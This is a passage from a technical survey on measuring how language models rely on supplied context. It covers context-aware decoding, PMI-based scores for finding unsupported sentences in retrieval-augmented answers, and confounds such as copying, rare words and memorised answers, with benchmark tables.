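| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 | 4.5 → 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 82.8 → 25.0 | 5.3 → 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 86.0 → 36.3 | 1.0 → 0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 93.8 → 72.5 | 1.8 → 0.5 |

With a false passage, amplification could lower scores only slightly, because these models were almost always wrong under ordinary decoding too. The large drops in score came with correct passages. Some of these errors were in format, because amplification also changes the odds of stopping versus continuing. Llama 3 kept writing after giving the answer, and Qwen stopped too soon, cutting "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Exact matching counts both as errors. A more lenient score based on shared words also fell, but by less (from 70.8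 to 41.1 for Llama 3 in the first column).

Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the context less weight than usual, by moving Llama 3 8B's predictions three-quarters of the way from those it made without the passage to those it made with it. This raised accuracy from 2% to 71% when the passage corrected the model but cut it from 92% to 18% when the passage was false, so a fixed weight can't suit both cases.

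Their own method adjusts the weight at each token and favours the more confident prediction. With false passages, it raised accuracy to between 16% and 33%. But on Natural Questions, a standard set with correct passages, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 60.4% under ordinary decoding to 48.4%.

Other recent tests also find that the benefit depends on the passage. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that amplifying a single retrieved passage works well when the search results are good, and much less well as they get worse. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of changing how models use context. Two of them, COIECD and ACD, contrast predictions made with and without the context. COIECD favours the passage when it conflicts with the model's own answer, and ACD aims to make the model less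 sensitive to irrelevant passages. These are the accuracy figures for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on questions with Wikipedia passages.

| Accuracy (%) | Correct passage | False passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.4 | 28.6 | 52.2 |
| COIECD | 79.7 | 23.4 | 49.4 |
| ACD | 80.1 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

Here, favouring the passage lowered accuracy in all three conditions, even when the passage was correct. But both methods helped the seven-billion-parameter version when the passage was false and when it was irrelevant. Hagström and colleagues found no technique that handled all kinds of context well.

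Several newer methods therefore amplify the context selectively. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's first answer if the passage supports it, and repairs it otherwise. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* ignores the passage when it barely changes a confident prediction, uses ordinary decoding with the passage in most other cases, and amplifies only when the model is still uncertain. On a broad set of tasks, it scored 11 to 27 points higher than constant amplification, depending on the model. It amplified only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing that step made almost no difference, so most of its advantage came from not amplifying.

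### Stories by people and by models

In fiction, the continuation that best fits the context may also be the dullest. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 models with human writers, using stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. Each model read part of a story and wrote a next sentence with the same number of tokens as the original one. The model then scored both sentences with and without the preceding story.

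The human sentences had lower PMI for every model, by a median of 1.44 to 2.60 nats per token. Sui concludes that models depend too heavily on the story so far. But part of this gap is guaranteed, because a model's average score on text it sampled with the context can't be negative, whereas the average for human text can. Subtracting the no-context term doesn't cancel a model's advantage in scoring its own text, contrary to Sui's argument, because the model sampled that text from its predictions with the story.

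Sui's check with an independent scorer gives better evidence. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to score the *New Yorker* sentences written by humans and by four other models. The gap between human and model sentences shrank from 1.56–2.20 nats to 0.42–0.62 nats, but it kept the same direction for all four models. So the human sentences probably depend less on the preceding story, but the difference is much smaller than the main results suggest.

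Sentences that depended less on their context also tended to get slightly higher quality ratings. The average rank correlation between PMI and quality was −0.106 for human sentences and −0.076 for the models' sentences. A single model trained on experts' preferences produced the ratings. These correlations are too small to be useful for judging individual sentences.

The study also reports a second score, called CPMI, which often disagrees with PMI. Despite its name, it isn't the conditional PMI defined earlier:

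$$\mathrm{CPMI} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in B} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The first sum covers every token. The second covers only the set *B* of tokens whose log-probability is below −2 nats with the story present. For tokens in *B*, the two terms together equal PMI with its sign reversed. For every other token, CPMI includes only the token's surprise with the story, not its probability without the story.

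Suppose the story raises one token's log-probability from −4 to −1. That token adds 3 to the PMI total and 1 to the CPMI total. If the story raises another token's log-probability only from −4 to −3, that token adds 1 to PMI and −1 to CPMI. Both scores are higher for the first token, although CPMI is supposed to measure uncertainty and PMI is supposed to measure predictability.

Human sentences have higher surprisal under the models, which raises the first part of CPMI. They also contain more tokens that pass the threshold, each of which adds a negative number to the second part. Whether the human score is higher or lower depends on which effect is larger. In the *New Yorker* results, the two parts changed by +2.00 and −1.70 for Qwen3 4B Instruct, so CPMI was higher for the human sentences. For Gemma 3 4B Instruct, they changed by +2.18 and −3.33, so CPMI was lower. Sui reads the second part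 as a sign that people rely more on context at uncertain moments, but that part contains only probabilities computed without the context, so it can't show this.

### When more reliance makes the output worse

Hagström and colleagues measured context use separately from accuracy, and accuracy can fall when context use rises. In one of their tests, a short passage states a false version of a simple fact. With the default prompt, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct followed the false statement 4.9% of the time and gave the true answer 81.0% of the time. With a prompt selected to improve context use, these figures were 95.3% and 3.2%.

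A passage can also mislead without stating anything false. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, a model without a passage correctly dated the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978". On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% correctly without the passage and 29% with it.

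For factual questions, the effect of more reliance depends on both the model and the context.

| | Context points to the right answer | Context points to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right without context | Little to gain | Quality falls |
| Model wrong without context | Quality rises | One error may replace another |

The table assumes that the model can use the context properly. TowerInstruct's translations got worse even with the genuine conversation.

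Anyone who plans to choose outputs by their score can first sort a set of questions with known answers into these four groups. If misleading contexts are rare in the set, the highest-scoring outputs may be better on average even if the wrong answer scores higher in most cases where the context is misleading.

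## Using the score to find unsupported sentences

The documents often support all but one or two sentences of a summary or long answer. Reliance scores can help find those unsupported sentences. When a document contains what a sentence says, supplying the document usually makes the sentence more probable. A sentence whose probability hardly rises is therefore more likely than the others to be unsupported.

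The inference is only probable, because it can fail in both directions. In the Paris example, the passage supports the answer but adds only 0.02 nats. An unsupported sentence can also gain a lot. If a report says that sales fell by 5% and the summary says they rose by 5%, the report makes "sales" and "5%" much more probable, and these gains can outweigh the loss on "rose". *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives misreadings of this kind as the reason for not relying on context influence alone. Measuring how often the inference holds requires human labels.

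### Earlier scores for whole summaries and replies

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score called CoCo. A summarisation model computes the probability of the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs, first given the source article and then given the article with the parts relevant to the summary masked. CoCo is the average fall in probability between the two. Xie and colleagues didn't use an empty article because their model had always been given an article in training, and without one it could give almost every word a probability near zero.

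In their example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American". CoCo is 0.63 for "Monday", 0.41 for "Augusta" and 0.03 for "American". Woods is American, but that isn't in the article, so the low score is correct. But if the model already expected the word, "American" would have scored about as low even if the article had called him an American.

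With whole sentences masked, CoCo's scores correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of 235 news summaries, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier measure. On a set of one-sentence summaries, which reword their articles more, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.20.

*Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduces FFLM, a score that combines three changes in probability, all computed with a general seven-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how strongly each change correlates with human ratings on three sets of summaries.

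| What FFLM compares | FRANK, longer summaries | QAGS, longer summaries | FRANK, one-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary, with and without the article | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The article, with and without the summary | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| The summary given the article, with and without an extra copy of the summary in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| All three combined | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

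The first row is the closest to conditional PMI, and it is weak on its own. The third contributes most of the performance, but it probably doesn't measure reliance. A model that has a copy of the summary in its prompt can repeat it, so that probability will be close to 1 whatever the article says. The score is then mostly the summary's ordinary likelihood given the article.

Conditional PMI did better on chatbot replies. Nandwani and colleagues tested their version, PMI-Faith, on 11,059 replies that people had labelled as fully supported by a document, not fully supported, or generic. It identified the fully supported replies with an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.804 for the best existing measure, which counts shared words. Leaving the conversation out of both terms lowered the AUC to 0.861. Some of this success may be due to the generic replies, which counted as unsupported, because a document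 should hardly change their likelihood.

### Scoring each sentence

These scores give one number for a whole summary or reply, so they don't identify which sentence is wrong. Bouke tested the same idea on individual sentences. A model scores a fixed answer under seven conditions: with the full context, with no context, and with each of five chunks of the context removed in turn. The main score, called the gap, is the sentence's conditional PMI per token, with the earlier sentences of the answer left in place. It needs only the first two conditions. A lower gap makes the sentence more suspicious. Calculating the gap requires no training, and labels are needed only to choose a threshold.

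The study used three public collections.

| Collection | Texts | Sentences | Labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 600 news summaries, answers and descriptions of business data | 4,191 | 534 |
| TofuEval | 884 summaries of meetings | 2,415 | 446 |
| RAGBench | 598 short answers to questions | 2,951 | 776 |

Bouke put 60% of the source documents in a development set and tested on the rest. All the sentences about one document went into the same set, because a trained detector might otherwise recognise wording it had already seen.

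Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored answers that none of them had written. On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the model. With the best model, a random unsupported sentence got a more suspicious score than a random supported one about three times in four. Perplexity, which uses only the probabilities with the context present, had an AUC of 0.597 to 0.666. Model size made little difference to the gap's AUC, which was 0.717 with the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.745 with one nearly ten times larger.

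Bouke also trained a simple classifier on six features from the seven conditions, plus perplexity and length. With the largest model, this raised the AUC to 0.773. The classifier detected invented details (0.770) and contradictions of the source (0.777) about equally well.

### How an average hides a bad sentence

Suppose an answer has ten sentences of equal length. Nine gain 0.8 nats per token from the context, and the tenth, which is invented, gains 0.05, so the answer's average is 0.73. A second answer has ten supported sentences that each gain 0.6, perhaps because the model already knew more of the material. The average ranks the second answer below the first, even though only the first contains an invented sentence. The average also can't identify the invented sentence, because it is a single score for the whole answer.

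Bouke ranked the same sentences by each sentence's own gap and by the gap of the whole answer, which is similar to what ConSens measures. The table gives AUCs for the largest scoring model.

| | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bad sentences, by the sentence's gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Finding bad sentences, by the answer's gap | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.535 |
| Finding answers with a bad sentence, by the lowest sentence gap | 0.814 | 0.697 | 0.643 |
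| Finding answers with a bad sentence, by the answer's gap | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.604 |

In Bouke's paired comparisons, sentence scoring was better at finding bad sentences by 0.057, 0.033 and 0.071, and none of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. For whole answers, the lowest gap was clearly better than the average on RAGTruth and TofuEval. Its advantage on RAGBench, and on RAGTruth with the smaller scoring models, could be due to chance.

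Human labels can hide bad sentences in the same way. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if every sentence has support. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people who label whole summaries apply that rule. The study had five language models judge each sentence separately, then compared the people's labels with each model's lowest and average judgments for the summary. On two of four collections, the labels agreed better with the average than with the lowest for all five models, and on the other two for three of the five. The study also checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

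According to Jia and colleagues, a summary's rating in the FRANK and QAGS collections is the average of its sentences' ratings. Tests on these collections therefore favor scores that average, and they don't show how well the older scores, CoCo and FFLM, would detect a single unsupported sentence.

### Why the plain gap beats the divergences

Bouke's features include the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context. This divergence uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so one might expect it to do better than the gap. These are the AUCs of each feature used alone on RAGTruth, with the largest model.

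| Feature | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gap between full context and none | 0.745 |
| Fall in likelihood when one chunk is removed | about 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 |
| The two divergence features | 0.65 and 0.61 |

The likely reason is that a divergence doesn't depend on which word the answer contains at that position. Suppose the minutes of a meeting raise the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.1 to 0.8 and lower that of "Monday" from 0.8 to 0.1. The divergence is 0.31 nats whether the next word in the summary is "Tuesday" or "Monday". The gap is +2.08 for "Tuesday", which the minutes support, and −2.08 for "Monday", which they contradict.

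Removing single chunks does worse for another reason, since it misses evidence that other chunks repeat.

### Comparison with trained verifiers

A more direct approach is to ask a model whether the documents support the sentence. Bouke compared the gap with five verifiers on the same sentences. Three are models trained to judge whether one text supports another: a general entailment classifier, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The fourth is ContextCite, which estimates each chunk's effect by removing chunks at random. The fifth is a 14-billion-parameter language model used as a judge. The table gives the best version of each.

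| AUC | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| All features, with a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The judge was the most accurate on all three collections. MiniCheck came second on RAGTruth when it read the full context, but its AUC fell to 0.792 when it read one chunk at a time. Some statements need evidence from several places. In an example from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives its length, and no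 short excerpt contains all three sentences.

The gap's main attraction is its low cost. Bouke estimated the billions of arithmetic operations that each method needs per sentence on RAGTruth.

| Method | Operations (billions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, full context | 717 | 0.831 |
| All features, 14-billion-parameter model | 17,897 | 0.773 |
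| Language model as judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

The version of Bouke's detector that uses the least computation needs about 1/47 as much as the judge, but its AUC is 0.717. The other version reaches 0.773 but needs nearly as much computation as the judge. MiniCheck needs only 1.7 times as much computation as the first version and is far more accurate than both. Anyone who can run MiniCheck on their documents therefore has little reason to choose the gap to save computation. The gap makes more sense where no trained verifier suits the language or subject.

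Combining the two approaches helps only the weaker verifiers. Adding the reliance features raised the AUC of the entailment classifier, ContextCite and the chunk-by-chunk versions of AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.03 to 0.07. It made no clear difference to the judge or the full-context MiniCheck on RAGTruth, and on TofuEval it lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851.

Wu and colleagues had more success with SynCheck, which combines the model's confidence, the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the context, and an AlignScore check in a small trained classifier. For sentences written by Llama 2 7B, SynCheck's average AUC over six tasks was 0.831, compared with 0.799 for AlignScore alone and 0.803 for MiniCheck. Since the classifier uses several signals, the average doesn't show how much the divergence contributed.

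*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares the scoring model's internal representation of each answer token with and without the documents, and trains a small network on human labels to recognise unsupported tokens. It also accounts for indirect dependence, which ContextCite can miss, as when a person's age follows from a birth year given earlier in the answer. It subtracts the changes in the earlier tokens that the current token draws on, and gives the network both the original and the corrected change.

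On RAGTruth's question-answering texts, CORTEX had an AUC of 0.924 to 0.937 for single tokens. These figures aren't comparable with Bouke's, which are for sentences and mostly need no labels. With Qwen3 8B as the scoring model, the comparison with and without documents alone had an AUC of 0.907, the same as the best rival method, which reads the answer only with the documents present. Correcting for earlier tokens raised the AUC to 0.916, and smoothing the scores, so that neighbouring tokens tend to be classified the same way, raised it to 0.937.

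### Errors missing from the labels

The RAGTruth results depend on labels that miss many errors. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth examples, the number of passages marked as unsupported rose from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a detector that correctly flags one of the missed errors is scored as making a false positive.

Let *A* be the true AUC and ε the share of "supported" sentences that are really unsupported. If the detector scores the errors annotators missed like the ones they marked, it can separate the two groups only at chance, so the measured AUC is (1 − ε)*A* + 0.5ε. For example, a true AUC of 0.80 and an ε of 0.2 give a measured AUC of 0.74. But annotators may have missed these errors because they were subtle, and the detector may also score them less accurately. In that case, the true AUC could be lower than the measured one.

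### Why short answers are harder

All the methods did worse on RAGBench, and the gap fell to 0.603. Bouke mainly attributes this to memory. If the model already knows a supported answer, as with "Paris", the passage barely raises the answer's likelihood, so the answer looks unsupported. The question-answering format doesn't seem to be the problem, because the trained version of the detector had an AUC of 0.800 on RAGTruth's question-answering texts.

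Memory probably isn't the whole explanation. MiniCheck judges support directly, without using the difference that memory shrinks, yet its AUC fell even further, from 0.831 to 0.647. Truncation may be one cause. Bouke cut contexts to 1,800 tokens and answers to 256, which removed text from 23.4% of the RAGBench cases and left as little as 11.7% of the longest contexts. If the supporting passage was cut, a supported sentence will look unsupported whichever method is used. Bouke didn't test how much this mattered. Most of the sample also comes from one set of biomedical questions, where the AUC was about 0.61, so the result may not apply to short answers in general.

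### The passage to check

The detector also uses the five removals to suggest where a reviewer should look. For each sentence, it returns the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's likelihood most. Three annotators graded these chunks for 120 supported sentences from RAGTruth. They found that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. In a larger check of 556 sentences, a language model rated 88.1% of the returned chunks as at least partly supporting the sentence, compared with 16.4% of randomly chosen chunks.

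Each chunk is about a fifth of the context, or up to 360 tokens, so the reviewer still has to find the relevant line. The detector also returns a chunk when a sentence is unsupported, and neither check covered these cases. A reviewer who finds nothing relevant in the chunk therefore needs to search the rest of the context before rejecting the sentence.

### Ranking sentences for review

A detector with this accuracy is best used to decide which sentences a person reads first. AUC measures only the ranking, so the user must still choose a cut-off, and the right one depends on how common errors are. Bouke chose his RAGTruth sample so that half of the answers contained an error, and about 13% of the sentences were unsupported. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use.

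Suppose a cut-off flags 54% of unsupported sentences and 20% of supported ones. These percentages roughly correspond to an AUC of 0.745 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The table shows the result for 1,000 sentences at two error rates.

| | 127 unsupported, as in the sample | 20 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences flagged | 69 | 11 |
| Supported sentences flagged | 175 | 196 |
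| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 5% |

At the lower rate, 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms. The ranking is still useful, since reading the 207 flagged sentences finds 11 errors, while reading 207 random ones would find about four. But software that deleted every flagged sentence would remove 196 sound ones and leave nine errors. Sending only the flagged sentences to a stronger verifier would reduce the false alarms, but it would still miss those nine errors.

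A user can set the cut-off by labeling each sentence in a random sample of real outputs as supported or unsupported, then counting the missed errors and false alarms at each possible value. The best choice depends on how many sentences people have time to read and how harmful a missed error would be. The user needs a new sample when the scoring model or the type of document changes, because either change can affect the typical size of the gap.

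## Telling real reliance from artefacts

Length and format effects, duplicate passages and poor predictions without context can all distort a likelihood score. The passage's topic, its wording or a few rare words can also make the score too high. The score can be too low if the model could already predict the answer without the passage, or if earlier parts of the scored text already contain the passage's information.

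### High scores from the topic alone

Suppose a council's minutes record that it postponed a vote on a tram line. The minutes make "council", "tram" and "line" more probable in any sentence, including the false one "The council approved the tram line." Bouke points out that someone could exploit this by borrowing words from the source.

Liu and Chu found the same effect with simple facts. Putting the sentence "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo raised the probability of the false answer "Tokyo is part of France". Such false answers could gain more probability than the correct answer.

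If the context supplies only the topic, the gain falls on the subject's vocabulary and not on the word that makes the claim, such as "approved". One test is to score the sentence again after a passage on the same topic that lacks the key fact. An unrelated passage isn't a strict enough control. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of a conversation's real previous turn with an unrelated one. The real turn also shares a topic, and perhaps words, with the reply, so the comparison can't show that the reply imitates the previous turn's grammar.

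Another test needs no extra passage. Write a rival sentence *y′* that differs from *y* only in the claim ("postponed" for "approved"), and subtract its score:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{PMI}(y; c \mid x) - \mathrm{PMI}(y'; c \mid x)$$

The original sentence and its rival share their subject words, so most of the topic's effect cancels. If Δ is near zero, the passage made the subject more likely without favouring the claim. Without the passage, the rival should be about as probable as the original, because a sentence that starts out less likely has more room to gain.

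### High scores from copied wording

A sentence becomes much more probable once it has appeared in the prompt, whether or not it answers the question. In Liu and Chu's tests on six models, repetition raised log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token, or about 20 for a ten-token sentence. Repeating false statements also made them more probable.

Shorter repeats matter too. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, doubled the preceding text given to three models as they predicted the words of six books. The added text tended to help more in predicting a token when it contained the same five-token sequence ending in that token, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53.

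Long word sequences shared by the passage and the scored text are the obvious sign of copying. Two edits to the passage help to show how much they matter:

- Reword the passage but keep its meaning. If the gain disappears, it came from the wording.
- Keep the wording but reverse the meaning, for example by adding "It is not true that". If the gain remains, the score doesn't reflect what the passage claims.

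With an open model, researchers can also disable the components responsible for copying. Liu and Chu found that disabling a particular set of attention heads, 2% to 4% of the total, cut the average copying gain from 2.02 to 1.11. Disabling the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. But the context in their experiments never contained the right answer, so they couldn't check whether the same heads also help a model use a good passage. A score that falls when these heads are disabled may therefore reflect real use of the context as well as copying.

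Copying is still a form of reliance. It misleads only when someone takes the score as evidence that the model used the passage's meaning.

### High scores from a few rare words

A token with a probability of one in a million can gain up to 13.8 nats, while one with a probability of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3. One unusual surname can therefore add more to a sentence's score than all the other words combined.

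Rare words also start especially low when the model has little to go on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, show that models with uninformative prompts fall back on how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They split a model's prediction for the next token *w* into two factors:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{freq}}$ is the token's overall frequency, *L* is what the context contributes, and λ measures how strongly frequency affects the prediction. λ is higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the", and it falls as the coherent context gets longer.

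Suppose a passage lowers λ from 0.8 to 0.3 and leaves *L* unchanged for two words, one 1,000 times rarer than the other. The rarer word gains 0.5 × ln 1,000, or about 3.5 nats, relative to the common one, although nothing in the passage favours it.

Random tokens are a poor control for this effect, because λ stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the text. It also jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. An unrelated passage may therefore leave part of the effect in place, so a same-topic passage is again the better control.

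Sorting the tokens by gain shows whether a few of them account for most of the score. If a 20-token sentence gains 10 nats and a surname accounts for 8 of them, the mean is 0.5 per token, but the other 19 tokens average only about 0.1. This is reasonable if the question was who won a prize, because the surname is the answer. But if the sentence claims that this person refused the prize, the surname's gain shows only whom the passage is about. Replacing the name with a common one in both the passage and the sentence, then scoring again, shows how much of the gain was due to the name's rarity.

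### Low scores from memory and from earlier text

When a model already knows the answer, as with "Paris", it gives that answer a high probability even without the passage. It's useful to report the highest possible score, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, beside each actual score. When this maximum is close to zero, only a different kind of test, such as changing the fact in the passage, can show whether the model relies on the passage.

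Earlier parts of the scored text can also lower a token's score by making the token easy to predict without the context, as "San" does for "Diego". Hu and colleagues found this pattern within nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, where the first token gained more from extra context than the later ones.

It also happens between sentences. Suppose an answer reads "The meeting is in San Diego. Members should book rooms in San Diego early." These are invented log-likelihoods for its second sentence.

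| Text before the second sentence | Without the notice | With the notice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sentence | −9.0 | −8.8 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | −13.0 | −8.9 | 4.1 |

The gain of 0.2 is the second sentence's correct share of the whole answer's score, because the first sentence's score already includes the location. The gain of 4.1 shows that the second sentence also depends on the notice, but adding 4.1 to the first sentence's score would count the same information twice.

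The effect may be common in long answers, because most words need only nearby text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text three models needed to predict the next token of long documents. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. These figures probably overstate the share for text in general, because the study included only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. Still, late in a long answer, the last 96 tokens often all belong to the answer.

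If a fact shows a large gain where it first appears and almost none where it is repeated, the first mention may be lowering the later score. Scoring the later sentence without the earlier ones tests this, provided that it still makes sense alone.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

Written reasoning is the most important case of information carried forward. Let *r* be the reasoning and *a* the final answer. By the chain rule,

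$$\log \frac{p(r, a \mid x, c)}{p(r, a \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(r \mid x, c)}{p(r \mid x)} + \log \frac{p(a \mid x, c, r)}{p(a \mid x, r)}$$

Suppose the document raises the log-likelihood of the reasoning by 12 nats because the reasoning quotes it. Given that reasoning, the document raises the answer's probability only from 0.97 to 0.98, which adds 0.01 nats to its log-likelihood. The full score is 12.01 nats, so scoring only the answer misses nearly all of it.

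That total isn't a measure of how much the answer depended on the document either. A model could quote a document at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway. To measure the answer's dependence, we need its probability over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x, c) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, c)\, p(a \mid x, c, r)$$

We can't list every possible *r*, but we can estimate the sum by running the model repeatedly. Suppose it gives this answer in 90 of 100 runs with the document and in 5 of 100 without it. The answer's own score is then ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89 nats. The chain rule also lets us score the answer first and the reasoning second, so the remaining 9.12 nats are the reasoning's gain given the answer. This gain comes from the document's wording, its details and the route to the answer.

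The answer's own score can be larger than the total for a single output, but not on average if the model that scores the outputs also sampled them with the document. In that case, the average gain of the reasoning given the answer is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

Many commercial models hide their reasoning, but repeated runs still work because each run includes whatever reasoning the model did. The estimate is rough when one count is small. For example, counts of 90 and 5 out of 100 runs give a 95% range of about 2.0 to 3.7 nats. But without the hidden text or its probabilities, nobody can calculate the 12 nats or tell which step used the document.

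Some models let users switch off reasoning. Liu and Chu did this with Qwen3 so that the scored text would contain only the answer. This makes the likelihoods easy to interpret, but the model may use its context differently when reasoning is on.

### Changing the fact in the passage

If a passage matches what the model learned in training, both lead to the same answer. Editing the passage to state a different fact makes them conflict. For example, we could edit the encyclopaedia passage to say that the capital of France is Lyon.

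| Passage | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" | Log-odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| Edited | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.8 |

The edit moves the log-odds by 10.0 nats, although the original passage's conditional PMI was only 0.02. This comparison doesn't use a no-context condition, and the two passages share their topic, length and style. It shows that the answer depends on the passage's claim. It can't show whether "Paris" originally came from the passage or from memory, since either would have been enough.

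Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, include such a test in their benchmark, PFaithBench. It has 791 questions that come with both an original passage and one whose facts contradict the real world. They told the models to answer only from the passage and to say "I don't know" if the passage didn't give enough information. These are the percentages for three of the 39 models.

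| Model | Right, original passage | Right, edited passage | Wrong, edited passage | "I don't know", edited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 89.6 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 51.7 | 13.8 |

An answer about an edited passage is scored as correct if it matches the edited fact. The models seldom declined to answer, so most failures were wrong answers. Many of these may have stated the real-world fact, but the scoring doesn't separate them from other wrong answers.

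### Are edited passages a fair test?

A false passage may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A model that relies on ordinary documents might still reject an implausible statement, and the test would then underestimate its reliance. This could partly explain the models' lower accuracy on edited passages.

The opposite error is also possible. Niu and colleagues put a true statement ("Japan is in Asia") or a false one ("Japan is in Africa") before a question about where Greece is. Across such questions, false statements raised the probability of their own final word more than true ones did. A model may therefore repeat an edited fact partly because the edited words are unexpected.

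Instructions also affect the results. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, changing the prompt was enough to make Qwen2.5 32B follow false statements. A single percentage from an edited-fact test therefore reflects how a model behaves under particular instructions.

Better editing can reduce these problems:

- Change facts that could easily have been different, such as a date, a price or the number of a meeting room. Moving a capital city invites disbelief.
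- Change every mention of the fact, and anything else in the passage that depends on it.
- Make several versions with different values and check that the answer follows each one.
- Include a control edit that rewords the same sentence without changing the fact. If this also changes the answer, the editing itself is disturbing the model.

Someone should also read the edited passages, because faulty ones add errors to a benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove the key information from passages, two postgraduate students checked its work. They approved 762 of 1,000 ordinary examples and 791 of 1,000 examples that paired original and edited facts.

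### Puzzles that need their examples

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about something the model is unlikely to know. Majmudar and Filatova did this with 53 linguistics olympiad puzzles, which supply all the examples a solver should need. The puzzles averaged 16 examples each, and the researchers removed one at a time.

Their Question Damage Score predicts which removals matter, without running a model. For example *j*, it is

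$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

A word counts as needed if it appears in the question or its official answer. In 46 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. In the other seven, removing any single example would not eliminate any needed word.

Three models tried each puzzle in full, with a random example removed, and with the highest-scoring example removed. They were told to use only the information given and to write "N/A" if a question had no answer. The table shows the average share of answers that exactly matched the official ones.

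| Model | All examples | Highest-scoring example removed | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 | 0.270 |

All three models clearly depended on the examples as a whole. Removing a single example had a small effect, and only Gemini's fall was statistically significant. The average fall was small partly because one missing example affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

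The models seldom detected that something was missing. Across 106 altered puzzles, removals never caused GPT-5.4 to start abstaining. They caused Gemini to do so on two puzzles and Claude on 21, but Claude's cases were split almost evenly between random removals (10) and targeted ones (11).

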